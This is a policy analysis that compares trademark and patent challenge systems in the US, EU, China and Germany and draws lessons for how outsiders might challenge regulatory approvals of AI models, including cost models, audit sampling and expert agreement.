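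For the first five years after registration, a petitioner can rely on almost any reason why the office should have refused the mark, including that it resembles the petitioner's older mark. After that only a few grounds remain, and resemblance to an older mark is not one of them. The petitioner can still argue, for instance, that the owner obtained the registration by fraud, has abandoned the mark or has never used it, or that the word has become the ordinary name for the product. The limit protects owners who have built a business on the name, much as the patent office began protecting patent owners' "settled expectations" in 2025. But Congress set the five years by statute, so both sides know in advance when the period ends.

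The filing fee is $600 for each class of goods. The Board opens the case within about a day and gives the owner 40 days to answer. If the owner doesn't answer, the Board allows another 30 days and then enters a default judgment, so the petitioner wins without having to prove anything. Such a case takes three to four months, according to Leighton's *The Implementation and Effectiveness of Trademark Expungement and Reexamination Proceedings* (2025).

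If the owner answers, the parties exchange documents, question each other's witnesses and file briefs, which commonly takes two to three years. Trademark attorneys told GAO that the cost varies too much to give an average, but a case that goes to a decision probably costs each side tens of thousands of dollars, and sometimes more than $100,000.

Few cancellation cases reach a trial, final briefs or a judgment on the papers. In *Zara's Owner Wins on Summary Judgment as TTAB Contested Filings Rise 5.5%*, Katzenberg (2026), who runs a trademark search company, counted the Trademark Trial and Appeal Board's records for April to June 2026. Of the 642 cancellation cases that ended in those months, 324 (50.5%) were defaults, 224 (34.9%) ended in a withdrawal or a pause for settlement talks, and only eight got that far. Katzenberg also lists eight final rulings on the merits in cancellation cases,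 in which the Board granted two petitions, granted one in part and denied five.

The defaults show that a cheap procedure can remove registrations that nobody defends. They don't show that all these marks were unused, because an owner who moved office and missed the notice also loses. Five denials out of eight are too few to support much, but they fit the guess that owners who pay to fight usually have a good defence.

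### Letting the office take over the case

Congress created two cheaper ways to challenge a registration in the Trademark Modernization Act of 2020, which took effect in December 2021. Both are limited to claims that the owner did not use the mark. Expungement covers products on which the owner has never used the mark, and challengers can request it from the third to the tenth year after registration. Reexamination covers products on which the owner was not yet using the mark by the required date, usually the application date, and challengers can request it only in the first five years after registration.

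If Brightpeak swore in 2023 that it was selling boots, but sold its first pair in 2024, an expungement request would fail because the company did eventually sell boots, but a reexamination would succeed because its statement was false when it was made.

*Experienced practitioners* (Schwab and Tarcu, 2025), a USPTO presentation for trademark lawyers, explains how to challenge the registration of a mark that wasn't used as claimed. Anyone may file a petition for $400 per class, without showing any interest in the mark. The petitioner has to describe its search for signs of use and attach what it found. A single internet search is not enough. Good evidence might be a record that a restaurant closed before the date on which it supposedly served customers, or a reverse image search showing that the owner's specimen is a stock photograph. For a medicine, the petitioner can check the FDA's database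 of approved drugs, since a company can hardly have been lawfully selling a drug that isn't listed there.

The office then takes about three months to decide whether the evidence makes a prima facie case, meaning one strong enough to succeed if nobody answers it. The petitioner cannot appeal a refusal to open the case, and has no further role if the office opens it. The office then writes to the owner, who has three months to prove use, and decides which products to remove from the registration. The owner can appeal that decision to the Board.

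Locus Link appealed after losing registrations for "evaporative air coolers" that are parts of cooling systems. It sold connectors that go into such coolers, and in 2024 the Board held that these were a different product.

Petitioners can stay anonymous by filing through a lawyer. The Director may demand to know who is behind a petition, but Leighton found no report of this happening up to January 2025. Anonymity protects small companies from retaliation, since a trademark owner who knows who filed can attack the petitioner's own registrations.

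A challenger whose reexamination petition fails can still pursue a cancellation case. Common Sense Press, a comic-book company, petitioned for reexamination of the mark "Comics Gate" while its cancellation case against the mark was pending. The owners proved use, then asked the Board to end the cancellation case, arguing that the reexamination had settled the question. In May 2023 the Board refused, reasoning that a petitioner who takes no part in a reexamination, and can't appeal it, shouldn't be bound by the result.

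From December 2021 to May 2025 the office received 608 petitions and opened 367 cases, according to Schwab and Tarcu. In 243 (75%) of the 323 finished cases, the owner lost registration for at least some products. Few people use the new route, even though the odds are good and a petition takes only a few hundred dollars and some research. The Board received 754 petitions to cancel in a single quarter of 2026, more than the new route had attracted in three and a half years.

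Part of the difference is that the Board hears many complaints unrelated to use. But attorneys who spoke to GAO also said the new route takes more work to start. The petitioner must first provide evidence that the trademark was not used, whereas a petition to the Board needs no evidence at first. If the petitioner expects the owner to ignore the case, winning by default at the Board is faster and can be cheaper. Attorneys also disliked giving up the chance to settle, since petitioners using the new route cannot withdraw a petition once they file it.

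The trademark office sometimes opens its own case after rejecting a poorly supported petition. In May 2024 it rejected a petition against the mark "Okydoky" for lack of evidence, and five days later it opened its own case against the same registration. Leighton found several examples of this. In another case, a petitioner pointed out that the same owner had a second registration with the same product photograph under a different name, but the office acted only against the first.

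### Making the owner prove use

The European Union Intellectual Property Office (EUIPO) registers trademarks for the whole EU without checking whether anyone uses them. Once a mark has been registered for five years, anyone can apply to have it revoked for non-use. The applicant needs no evidence, and the owner loses the mark unless they can prove it has been used.

Someone challenging an unused EU trade mark doesn't have to show an interest in the case, because EU courts have held that removing unused marks serves the general public. EUIPO's *Guidelines for Examination of European Union Trade Marks* (2025) state that the office can never start such a case itself. The office also doesn't ask for proof of use when an owner renews, so an unused mark can stay on the register for decades if no outsider challenges it.

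After the applicant pays €630, the office checks that the application is in order, forwards it to the owner and asks the owner for evidence of genuine use in the previous five years, such as dated invoices, catalogues and advertisements. Each side normally gets two rounds of written comments before the Cancellation Division decides. The loser pays a small fixed sum. In one case, the office revoked the mark entirely and ordered the owner to pay €1,080 (EUIPO, 2019).

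Requiring the owner to prove use reverses the usual burden of proof, because an owner who sells boots has the invoices, while an outsider would have to prove that no such sale took place anywhere in the EU. Even famous marks are not exempt. The broadcaster RTL had registered its logo for goods in 22 classes, and an individual applied in 2021 to revoke it. RTL could prove use only for advertising and related services, and argued that its reputation should protect the rest. The EU's General Court rejected that argument in 2025 (Pemsel, 2025, *General Court on abuse of revocation proceedings based on non-use*). The court did restore part of what the trademark office had revoked, because RTL's evidence covered a wider range of advertising services than the office had accepted.

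The General Court has also ruled that the office demanded too much proof from Gürok, a Turkish company that had registered its mark for household goods. The reversed burden of proof can lead to errors of this kind, since an honest owner with poor records can lose a mark it really uses.

| | US petition to cancel | US expungement or reexamination | EU revocation for non-use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may file | Someone who believes the registration damages them | Anyone, anonymously if they wish | Anyone |
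| Filing fee | $600 per class | $400 per class | €630 |
| Evidence needed to start | None | Documents that point to non-use | None |
| Who must prove the point | The challenger, unless the owner defaults | The owner, once the office opens the case | The owner |
| Can the office start a case? | No | Yes | No |
| Can the challenger withdraw? | Yes | No | Yes |

Between 2010 and 2017, outsiders filed nearly 12,000 applications to cancel EU marks on all grounds, or about 1,500 a year, according to EUIPO's *TM Focus Report 2010-2017 Evolution*. The register held more than 1.2 million marks by January 2018. In the same period, outsiders filed more than 139,000 oppositions, which EU law allows before a mark is registered. Companies seem much keener to stop new marks than to cancel registered ones, perhaps because they watch new applications for names like their own.

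### Fake shops and fake invoices

In the United States, people made false sworn statements on a large scale. GAO shows photographs from several applications in which the same flashlight carries a different logo each time. In 2021 the Commerce Department's inspector general estimated that 37% of the new applications the office had cleared for publication showed at least one sign of a digitally altered or mocked-up specimen, as Leighton reports. The office's examiners caught far fewer. Researchers counted 12,973 refusals for fraudulent specimens among the 2.15 million applications filed from 2012 through 2017, or 0.6%. A suspicious photograph isn't proof of fraud, and the two figures cover different years, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that examiners missed most fakes.

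Academics told GAO that two incentives lay behind the surge. Some local governments in China paid companies to register marks abroad, and online marketplaces gave advantages to sellers who had a US registration. Neither incentive depended on whether the mark was in use.

Faking evidence for the trademark office became an organised trade. Some filing firms set up "specimen farms", websites that look like online shops but exist only to produce this evidence. They list hundreds of unrelated products, often with the same picture under several brand names. Other firms forged invoices. Schwab and Tarcu describe some sets of invoices that all had the same tracking number and others with customer addresses that did not exist.

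The 2020 Act lets the Director open an expungement or reexamination without waiting for a petition. By May 2025 the office had opened 2,598 such cases, 91% of them against owners based in China. The 2,022 cases that had ended in cancellation removed 47,558 of the 47,625 listed products and services, and no case had ended with the owner keeping everything. Outsiders' petitions removed 5,908 products and services over the same period.

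Cancellations also sped up once the office learned to recognise the farms. The first 25,000 products and services took about three years to cancel, and USPTO's *Celebrating over 50,000 canceled goods and services* reports that the next 25,000 took three months. One farm can lead the office to hundreds of registrations with the same fault, while a petitioner interested in a single name has no reason to look for the others.

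The office can also punish the people who file. In January 2022 it sanctioned a Pakistani company that had posed as dozens of American businesses, and the order affected more than 5,500 applications and registrations. The company had forged clients' signatures and sent them letters with the office's seal, threatening legal action unless they paid for more filings. Later that year the office proposed sanctions against two other groups over falsified invoices and mocked-up shops. Those cases involved more than 2,200 and more than 5,300 filings, respectively.

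Sanctions worked better on pending applications than on marks already registered. GAO found that, as of 2024, the office had no way to enforce them against registrations on a large scale. It could close the accounts of the people responsible, but until it began verifying users' identities, they could open new ones with a different email address. The checks also compromised the privacy of some honest applicants, because the office asked for home addresses and accidentally exposed some of them online between February 2020 and March 2023.

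Outsiders who spot a fake can report it to the office's mailbox for scams, which received 1,378 messages in fiscal 2023, compared with 547 in the previous two years combined. Anyone can also send evidence about a pending application in a letter of protest. From late December 2021 to June 2023, the office received 122 letters alleging non-use and passed 58 to the examiner, and 18 of those led to a refusal.

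Fraud is much harder to prove to the Board than non-use. Bose renewed its Wave mark for tape recorders after it had stopped making them, because its lawyer believed that repairing old ones counted as use. In 2009 the Federal Circuit held that a false statement is fraud only if the owner meant to deceive the office, and that the challenger must prove this by clear and convincing evidence. Bose kept its registration for everything except tape recorders.

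In 2023 the same court held that the Board couldn't cancel a restaurant's trademark over a false statement in a later filing that strengthens a registration. The court reasoned that the law mentions only fraud in obtaining a registration. Owners may therefore risk less by lying after registration than by lying to obtain it.

### Sandra Pabst and the 850 applications

One weakness of the EU system is that an applicant can pay a fee to force a company to gather evidence, then offer to drop the case in exchange for something. The businessman Michael Gleissner appears to have done this on a large scale.

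In the second half of 2016 one of Gleissner's companies, Fashion TV Brand Holdings, applied to revoke several marks belonging to the German clothing group Peek & Cloppenburg, including "Sandra Pabst". Gleissner was linked to 850 revocation applications between 2015 and 2018, or 11% of all cancellation actions at the EU office in that period, according to CMS Law-Now's *EUIPO Grand Board decision against Gleissner* (2020). At €630 each, the fees come to more than €500,000, so fees alone did not stop a determined filer.

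The office's Cancellation Division rejected the Pabst application in September 2017 as an abuse. On February 11, 2020 the Grand Board, which handles the office's most important appeals, agreed in decision R 2445/2017-G. According to Pemsel, the board was persuaded by evidence that the applicant company existed only to file revocation applications and had filed 37 against the same owner, some with no chance of success. The company was using them to retaliate after the owner refused to sell its marks, and to force the owner to transfer them. Nobody appealed, so the decision became final, as EUIPO noted in a later case from the same series.

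The application failed because of the company's conduct, not because the owner had proved use. An unused mark can therefore stay registered if its challenger behaves improperly. In the OpenSky case, the US patent office instead punished the abuser and let the review continue. That seems the better approach when the public has an interest in the outcome, though it is harder on a company facing 37 cases at once.

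The office's appeal board followed the ruling when another Gleissner company brought 120 revocation actions against Apple. Its targets included "Macintosh", which Apple was plainly using, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Sherlock Systems C.V. v Apple Inc*.

But filing many applications doesn't by itself prove abuse. CMS's *Abuse of law and process in trade mark cancellation proceedings* reports a later case in which the board found no abuse, although the challenger had filed 68 applications against one owner between 2015 and 2019. In the RTL case, the General Court held that the law doesn't require a challenger to act in good faith. The applicant in that case had filed only two applications and wanted to use the name herself. Pemsel concludes that the exception will probably catch only people who make a business of filing and try to extort money from owners.

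The American expungement rules deal with the same problem more simply. A petitioner can't withdraw, and the office will carry on with the case regardless, so the owner gains nothing by paying the petitioner to drop it.

### Mass filings in China

China made challenges easier than the EU did, but later had to tighten its rules. Its law lets anyone ask the trademark office, the China National Intellectual Property Administration (CNIPA), to cancel a mark that the owner has not used for three years in a row. The owner has to prove use. According to CTILS, a printed search result for the mark and its owner's name used to be enough to start a case.

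Some filers exploited China's non-use cancellation process by targeting marks at random and then contacting the owners to profit from the threat, according to Marks & Clerk's *China CNIPA raises threshold for trade mark non-use cancellations yet problems persist*. Mondaq's *Recent trends on trademark non-use cancellation applications in China* mentions an allegation that one mark faced more than 60 such applications. A company that successfully defends its mark may have to do so again within months against a different filer.

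From the second half of 2024, the office asked people who filed many cancellation applications in a short time to explain why, according to Zhang's *Tightening oversight of trademark non-use cancellation applications*. From January 2025 it also demanded more evidence. Zhao, of the same Beijing trademark firm as Zhang, writes that the office made the new requirements official on May 26, 2025.

Challengers in China now have to investigate whether the owner is still in business and whether it sells the listed products. They must search at least three online platforms and submit full screenshots of the first five pages of results from each, according to Managing IP's *Recent changes in examination criteria for non-use cancellation in China*. They may also have to sign a statement that their submissions are true and complete. Because the challenger must investigate first and the owner must still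 prove use, the Chinese procedure now resembles American expungement more than the EU procedure.

The rules may also hurt honest challengers. China has a long-standing problem with squatters, who register foreign companies' names before the companies do and then demand payment. Cancellation for non-use is one of the main defences, and IP Helpdesk's *China's CNIPA tightens screws* (2025), from the EU's advice service for small companies, calls the rule change a setback for efforts against squatting. Mondaq's *Do new developments in China's non-use cancellation system benefit overseas brand owners* explains that foreign companies often filed through shell companies to avoid being identified by the squatter and facing retaliation. A rule that questions who is filing and why can expose those companies as well as extortionists. Collecting screenshots is a lighter burden, since an honest challenger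 can do it in an afternoon, but so can a firm that files hundreds of cases and has search software.

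## When formal approval with later challenge beats full examination

Patent examiners check far more before they approve anything than the US trademark office does, and around 2000 many critics wanted them to check even more. In *Rational Ignorance at the Patent Office*, Lemley (2001) replied that the extra work would cost more than it saved. Rational ignorance is economists' term for choosing not to find something out because the answer costs more than it is worth. His argument is the best one for an AI office that approves complete paperwork and waits for challenges, though parts of it don't apply to AI.

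### The case for checking less

When Lemley wrote about patent examination, an examiner spent about 18 hours on an application, spread over two to three years. He accepted that this let many bad patents through, and courts struck down 46% of the patents whose validity they ruled on. He still opposed doubling the 18 hours.

Lemley's starting point was that most patents never matter to anybody. Each year the office granted about 150,000 patents, owners sued over at most 2,000, and about 100 cases reached trial. Nobody counted licences, but he guessed that owners sued over or earned royalties from about 5% of their patents. Owners let nearly two-thirds lapse early by not paying the renewal fees.

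He also thought that a bad patent does little damage while its owner neither licenses nor enforces it. Companies seldom search for patents they might be infringing, and many avoid reading other firms' patents, because a company that knowingly infringes may have to pay triple damages.

The patent office can't tell in advance which 5% of patents will matter. Outsiders find out when a patent's owner demands money from them. A company facing a lawsuit has good reason to look for evidence that the invention isn't new, such as an old Japanese catalogue that shows the same hinge, and its lawyers and experts may spend hundreds or thousands of hours on the patent. Lemley concluded that the office should give every application a modest examination and leave the detailed work to the few disputes where somebody cares about the answer.

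He estimated that doubling the examiners' time would add $1.52 billion a year to the cost of applications. He assumed it would stop a tenth of patents and so save $262 million, a tenth of what companies spent on patent suits and licence negotiations. Even if the extra hours let examiners catch every patent that a court would strike down, the saving would be $1.21 billion, still less than the cost.

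Bad patents also let owners demand a fee just below the cost of fighting them. Lemley estimated that doubling examination hours would prevent at most $443 million a year in such payments, which doesn't change the result either. But he tested his generous assumptions one at a time. If examiners stopped 46% of patents instead of 10%, they would also prevent about 4.6 times as many of these payments, worth roughly $2 billion, and the extra examination would save far more than it cost. Lemley considered both assumptions far too generous, and he may be right, but his conclusion is more sensitive to them than he suggested. Using newer estimates, Wasserman and Frakes (2019), in *Irrational Ignorance at the Patent Office*, concluded the opposite, that giving examiners more time saves more in later legal costs than it adds in examination costs.

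Lemley wanted to keep examination because he worried that a pure registration system would put too much of the burden on competitors. He also noted that examiners make applicants narrow claims that would otherwise cover whole industries. He preferred a compromise based on Japanese law, in which the patent office examines a company's filing only when the company asks, and the company can't enforce the patent until it passes. Examiners could then spend far more time on patents that somebody wants to use.

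How well this argument fits AI depends on what the office registers. The EU's planned database of high-risk systems may list thousands of hiring and credit-scoring tools, many with few customers, and Lemley's first observation probably holds there. A registry of frontier models would have far fewer entries. Perhaps a few dozen models a year would be large enough for the FRONTIER Act to cover, and many of them would have millions of users. An office that skipped examining them would save little and leave the models that matter most unchecked.

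With AI, outsiders also lack a signal of which approvals to challenge. A patent owner who wants money has to contact somebody, whereas a developer has no reason to reveal that its filter doesn't work. People harmed by a model may never learn that a model was involved. And a bad approval does its damage through ordinary use of the model, even if the developer never relies on the approval against another company.

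### One challenger pays and everybody benefits

Lemley assumed that somebody would challenge the bad patents that matter. Joseph Farrell and Robert Merges disputed this in a 2004 article, concluding that patents often create a "grave imbalance of incentives" between the owner and a potential challenger (quoted in the blog post *Further criticism of Lemley's "rational ignorance" at the USPTO*, 2004).

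Suppose a doubtful hinge patent costs each of ten bicycle makers $100,000 in royalties. A US patent review costs a challenger about $355,000 through the hearing, according to the lawyers' survey described earlier. If one company wins, the owner can no longer enforce the patent against any of the ten. Together they would save $1 million, but a company that pays for the review alone loses $255,000, so each waits for another to act. The owner has the whole $1 million at stake and so has reason to spend much more than any challenger. If all ten pay the same royalty, they can also pass most of it on to their customers, which gives them even less reason to fight.

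Farrell and Merges thought a cheaper review inside the patent office might help, and Congress later created one. Companies can also share the cost, as the members of Unified Patents do. But sharing works because each member can expect to save money.

A university laboratory that proves a model's filter is broken saves no money by doing so and might lose its access to the model. A rival developer is the outsider most likely to profit from a challenge, and it will choose its target by market share. A small company's model with poor safeguards and few customers may therefore go unchallenged even if it is the most dangerous one on the register.

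Challenges take time even when someone is willing to bring them. According to Lemley, courts reached a final decision on a patent's validity 8.6 years after grant on average. He took the delay seriously and answered that more examination would hold up all 275,000 applications a year to spare a couple of hundred patents a lawsuit. That is a fair answer when the delay mostly costs companies money, but an AI model's broken filter can harm other people while the case is pending.

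### Comparing the costs

These arguments can go into one sum. For each filing, the expected cost of an approval system is:

cost of checking and challenges + (share of filings that are bad and get through × harm per month × months until correction) + loss from blocking or delaying good filings

In this invented example, 5 in every 100 filings are bad, and each one the office approves does $50,000 of harm a month until the office revokes it, after 12 months on average. One office checks only the paperwork, so it approves all five. The other examines each filing in full for $40,000 and catches four of the five, but honest developers wait longer and it sometimes refuses a good model. Each challenge costs all parties a total of $250,000. The first office hears four challenges for every 100 filings, and the second hears fewer than one.

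| Average cost per filing (invented) | Paperwork check, later challenge | Full examination |
|---|---|---|
| Checking the filing | $1,000 | $40,000 |
| Challenges | $10,000 | $2,000 |
| Harm from bad filings until revocation | $30,000 | $6,000 |
| Blocking or delaying good filings | $2,000 | $30,000 |
| Total | $43,000 | $78,000 |

On these figures the paperwork check is much cheaper, and it stays cheaper until the harm from a bad filing reaches about $123,000 a month or correction takes about 30 months. Correction could take that long, since a European patent that goes through opposition and appeal can remain in dispute for four years.

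The calculation also shows what happens if Farrell and Merges are right. Suppose nobody challenges half of the bad filings, and these stay on the register for five years. The average time to correction then rises to 36 months. The paperwork check costs $103,000 per filing (a little less if fewer challenges mean lower legal bills), compared with $90,000 for full examination. The paperwork check is therefore cheaper only if outsiders actually challenge bad filings.

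### Harm that cannot be undone

The comparison so far assumes that the harm ends when the office revokes the approval. That is roughly true of a model that runs only on the developer's servers, because the developer can switch it off. But if the developer has published the model's weights, people will have copied them, and revoking the approval can't retrieve the copies.

If the harm continues for ten years whatever the office decides, and every other number stays the same, the paperwork check costs $313,000 per filing and full examination costs $132,000. Halving the time to correction would have saved the first office $15,000 per filing when revocation worked, but now it would save nothing. A single catastrophe soon after release, such as an attack with a biological weapon, has the same effect, because all the harm happens before anyone can file a challenge.

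Full examination costs less here only because the hypothetical examiners catch four out of five bad filings. If they caught one in five, it would cost about $318,000 per filing, slightly more than the paperwork check. For AI, the main question is how many bad filings examiners would catch. McKernon and colleagues opposed licensing partly because they considered safety tests too immature. If they are right, an office could spend a great deal on examination and prevent very little harm.

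When harm could be irreversible and tests are poor, neither system works well, and it may be better to keep the harm reversible. Lemley's Japanese compromise suggests that a developer could register on the basis of its paperwork and offer the model through its own servers, where a later challenge can still have an effect. The developer would have to pass a full examination before publishing the weights. By then, examiners would also have months of evidence about how people had used and attacked the model.

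### Why revocation rates are not error rates

Every version of this calculation needs the share of filings that are bad, which an office that checks only paperwork doesn't know. Offices publish revocation rates, but those don't measure that share.

Suppose a register holds 10,000 approvals. Outsiders challenge 200, and the office correctly revokes 80 of them, or 40%. If 100 of the 10,000 approvals were bad to begin with, 20 bad ones remain. If 1,000 were bad, 920 remain. The revocation rate is 40% in both cases, so we can't tell from it whether few or many bad approvals remain. We know only that at least 80 approvals, or 0.8%, were bad to begin with.

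The rate can mislead in either direction. Challengers prefer weak targets, which pushes it up, as in European oppositions. Settlements can push it either way, because owners of very weak patents and challengers with very weak cases both tend to avoid a ruling. In 1984 George Priest and Benjamin Klein modelled this process and predicted that the two sides would settle the clear cases and take the uncertain ones to trial, so under some conditions each side would win about half the time, however good or bad the underlying claims were.

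American patent owners lose about half of the rulings on validity. IPWatchdog's *Fallacy Dispelled* (2025) argues that this has virtually nothing to do with the quality of patents in general. That is true of the percentage, but a large number of revocations would still mean that at least that many patents were granted by mistake.

### Drawing approvals at random

An office can measure hidden errors directly by thoroughly examining a random sample of its approvals. If the office in the example examined 400 of its 10,000 approvals, it would find about 40 bad ones at a true error rate of 10%, and about four at 1%. Finding 40 would put the estimate at 10%, give or take about three percentage points. At $40,000 each, the audits would cost $16 million, compared with $400 million for examining every approval. The trademark audits that found so many unused marks work the same way.

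Examining only a sample of models saves little work if the register is small. An office with 40 frontier models would have to examine nearly all of them to get a useful estimate.

At the EPO, a separate unit of trained auditors reviews files that computers pick at random after the examiners and their manager have approved them, but before the patent is issued. The EPO reports that in 2025 the auditors found that examiners had wrongly assessed whether the invention was new or inventive in 6.6% of grants, against a goal of under 5%. They found at least one fault of any kind affecting validity in 11.2%. The office promises a margin of error of at most 2.5 percentage points. The novelty and inventiveness figure was 9.5% in 2022, but the drop is only slightly larger than that margin, so part of it may be chance.

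Because the audit comes before the patent is granted, the office can correct the files it samples, but similar faults presumably remain in the rest. The auditors are colleagues of the examiners, and the office decides what counts as a fault, so the 6.6% measures how often a second expert inside the EPO disagrees with the first. An auditor who uses the same databases as the examiner won't find a catalogue that is missing from them.

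### Correcting for who gets challenged

Researchers outside a patent office usually can't audit its files, so they start from contested cases and try to correct for how those cases were chosen. *Why most patents are invalid* (Henkel and Zischka, 2015) did this for Germany to estimate what would happen to a patent picked at random. The Federal Patent Court had completely invalidated 45% of the patents it judged between 2010 and 2012, and partly invalidated another 33%.

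The study combined 19 hours of interviews with 15 patent attorneys, lawyers and judges, a survey of 320 practitioners, and a statistical analysis of the court's rulings from those three years. All three methods gave similar answers. The court would strike down about 47% of randomly chosen patents completely and 82% at least in part, slightly more than in the cases it actually judged. According to UNU-MERIT's *Why most patents are invalid*, the summary of a talk by Henkel, fewer than half of German revocation cases reach a decision, and those that do involve stronger patents because the owners of weak ones tend to settle. If so, the court's figures understate how many patents are invalid.

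Henkel and Zischka think patents are struck down mainly because challengers find earlier publications that the examiner missed. Larger companies were significantly more likely to get a patent struck down completely, which suggests that having money to search for such publications helps. They recommend granting far fewer patents, perhaps a quarter of the current number, by requiring a much bigger inventive step.

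Other lawyers doubt that so few patents are valid. Schweizer (2016), in *Are most patents in Germany valid after all?*, points out that owners who lose part of a patent often accept a minor limitation and can still enforce the rest. He also reports an argument by the patent attorney Aloys Hüttermann that only about half of the companies sued for infringement attack the patent, presumably because the others think it is valid. If those others are counted as accepting the patent's validity, about 60% of litigated patents would survive, compared with 20% in the court's figures. But Schweizer notes that a company may leave a patent unchallenged simply because it expects to win on infringement, and Hüttermann admits that the number of cases he added was somewhat arbitrary.

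These estimates should also be treated with caution because the practitioners surveyed mostly see disputed patents, so their guesses about ordinary patents may not be independent of the court's figures. The statistical analysis also has to predict how the court would treat patents that have never been challenged. Researchers on an *Innovation and Entrepreneurship Research* project at the Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition believe that explicitly modelling which patents get challenged would give a more accurate estimate than earlier attempts.

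An American study with a similar aim produced a much lower number. Miller (2013), in *Where's the Innovation*, collected 980 patents on which courts had ruled whether the invention was new and not obvious. The courts had struck down 37% at least in part. Miller matched each patent with two others from the same filing date that had no such ruling, then used one equation to estimate how likely a patent was to reach a judge and another to estimate how likely the judge was to strike it down, allowing for hidden factors that affect both. With this correction, Miller estimated that courts would strike down 28% of all patents, 39% of software patents and 61% of patents owned by licensing firms.

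The correction raised the rate slightly in Germany and lowered it by a quarter in the United States. The countries' laws also differ, with American challengers needing clear and convincing evidence, and Miller left out some grounds of invalidity. Still, anyone using an AI office's revocation rate as its error rate can't know whether to adjust it up or down.

The EPO's 6.6% and the German 82% are harder to reconcile. They cover different patents, and the higher figure includes partial losses, but the biggest difference is probably effort. An auditor has limited time, while a company fighting for its product can pay people to search for months. AI audits would face the same problem, because an auditor may find a model's filter sound after a day of testing even though a team could break it in three months. An AI audit result therefore means little unless the office also publishes how long the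 auditors tried and what methods they used.

### Whether the judges would agree

All these calculations assume that somebody can correctly decide whether an approval is bad, but two experts examining the same AI safety claim may disagree. No study seems to have directly tested whether experts agree about regulatory filings, but a study of research proposals offers some indirect evidence.

In *TASTE* (2026), Baig, Joren and Benton asked ten AI safety researchers to score 135 safety research proposals written by the AI model Claude Opus 4.6. Four researchers scored each proposal separately, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and could change their scores. To measure agreement, Baig and colleagues checked whether one researcher's preference between two proposals matched the preferences of the researchers in the other pair.

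Researchers comparing pairs of proposals agreed 53% of the time before discussing them, barely better than chance, and 49% of the time afterwards. Agreement was clearly higher, at 68%, only for the 65 of 353 comparisons where researchers were strongly confident after discussion. The team then built a test of 92 pairs, keeping only those where the confident researcher had also scored one proposal at least two points higher on a five-point scale. Agreement on these was 77%. The best AI model matched the human preferences on 60% of them, so an office couldn't safely leave such decisions to software either.

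The researchers had only about six minutes per proposal before the discussion. A reader of the *TASTE* post on the forum LessWrong objected that this was too little for a considered opinion. Some disagreements came from misreading, which a proper hearing would mostly correct, but others were about how well a technique would work.

Choosing the better of two research ideas is also more a matter of taste than deciding whether a filter works. If the file says that the filter blocks 500 listed requests, anyone with access can run them and count how many are blocked. But if the standard requires "adequate" safeguards, the judge has to predict how the model will behave, which is much closer to choosing between research ideas.

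The 68% agreement gives a rough error rate. If each case has a right answer, and two judges are equally accurate and err independently, then 68% agreement means that each is right 80% of the time. (Both are right in 64% of cases and both wrong in 4%.) Suppose such a judge hears 200 challenges, and 80 of the approvals are bad. The judge would revoke 64 of the 80 bad approvals but also 24 of the 120 good ones, so more than a quarter of the revocations would be wrong.

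Three such judges deciding by majority would be right about 90% of the time. They would revoke about 72 of the bad approvals and 12 of the good ones, which is one reason to copy the patent offices' three-person panels. But AI safety researchers read the same papers and often trained in the same few places, so they are likely to share some of their mistakes, and a panel of them would probably be right less often.

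## Who may challenge an AI approval, on what grounds and at what price

Even a reliable panel can rule only on challenges that somebody brings. A legislature that wanted outsiders to challenge AI approvals would have to decide who may file, on what grounds, by when, with how much evidence and at whose expense. The patent and trademark offices settled these questions differently, and some of their rules suit AI better than others.

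Two cases can test the options. In the first, a laboratory finds, five months after a model is registered, that the model's filter against biological weapons requests doesn't work. In the second, the office receives forty petitions against one model in a week, under forty names but in nearly the same words, and obviously written by an AI. Thirty-nine offer nothing an official could check, but one includes a record of a real failure.

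### Who may file

Almost anyone can oppose a European patent. There is a practical case for the same rule in AI, because a record of a broken filter is the same evidence whether a professor or a competitor submits it. But an open procedure attracts more bad petitions, which take up officials' time.

Allowing only people whom a model has harmed to bring challenges would reduce the number of challenges, and it can work if the victims know what happened to them. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026) collects disputes over automated systems, including an Arkansas algorithm for allocating home care and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. In both, affected people and public-interest groups kept up the pressure until the authorities abandoned the system, which took seven years in Arkansas and eight in the Netherlands. Someone whom a hiring tool rejected could show a similar interest, but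 nobody could show one over the broken filter, because it threatens everyone and the harm hasn't happened yet.

Since December 31, 2025, *The Online Safety Super-Complaints (Eligibility and Procedural Matters) Regulations 2025* (2025) have let certain organisations send "super-complaints" about online platforms to Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom. Individuals can't file them, as Ofcom's *Online safety super-complaints* page explains. The organisation must represent users or the public, act independently of the platforms and regularly contribute to public debate as an expert. Ofcom has 30 days to decide whether the organisation qualifies and 90 more to respond. It may decide to do nothing, but it must publish its reasons.

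Accreditation keeps out some good complaints as well as careless ones. The consumer group Which? (2025) supported the scheme but warned that Ofcom's draft guidance would make it "very challenging" for organisations with robust evidence of harm to use it. The laboratory would probably fail the first test, since a university department doesn't represent the public in the required sense. It could still join a complaint led by a consumer group, because only the lead organisation has to qualify.

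Saparning's proposal would let insurers, infrastructure operators and regulators terminate an authorisation themselves. Insurers have a useful motive, since they lose money when a model they cover does harm. But an insurer that expected a large claim might revoke the authorisation to escape paying. It would be safer to let insurers file petitions and leave the decision to the office.

The best rule for AI is probably to let anyone file a challenge but give accredited organisations a guaranteed timetable. The laboratory could then file alone, or through an accredited consumer group if it wanted a quicker answer.

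A rule that lets anyone petition must also settle whether petitioners may remain anonymous. A laboratory may depend on the developer for access to the developer's models, and an employee with inside knowledge has more to lose. In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026), 57% to 67% of the whistleblowers suffered retaliation. The sample consists of famous cases, so the rate among less famous ones may differ.

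The office, however, needs to know whether one company is behind all forty petitions, or whether a foreign government is paying for them. European patent opposition lets nominees hide their clients, while US patent review requires petitioners to name everyone behind the case. An AI office could require petitioners to disclose their full names and funders in confidence, and reveal them to the developer only after finding abuse. Confidential details can leak, as applicants' home addresses did from the US trademark office, so people at serious risk should be able to file through a lawyer who doesn't give the office their name.

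### What a petition may allege

A short list of grounds makes cases predictable and keeps the office out of arguments about copyright or jobs, which belong elsewhere. But if the list is too short, the office has to leave in place a fault that somebody has proved. Saparning's list of revocation triggers is a useful comparison because it was written for AI:

| Ground | What the laboratory would show | Saparning's closest trigger |
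|---|---|---|
| False or incomplete filing | The developer's own test, run again, gives a worse result than the file reports | Inaccurate or incomplete evidence |
| Failure to meet the standard | The filter lets through more requests than the rules allow | None, unless an incident occurs or the regulator changes the threshold |
| Changed model | The version on sale fails where the registered version passed | A change beyond the approved scope |
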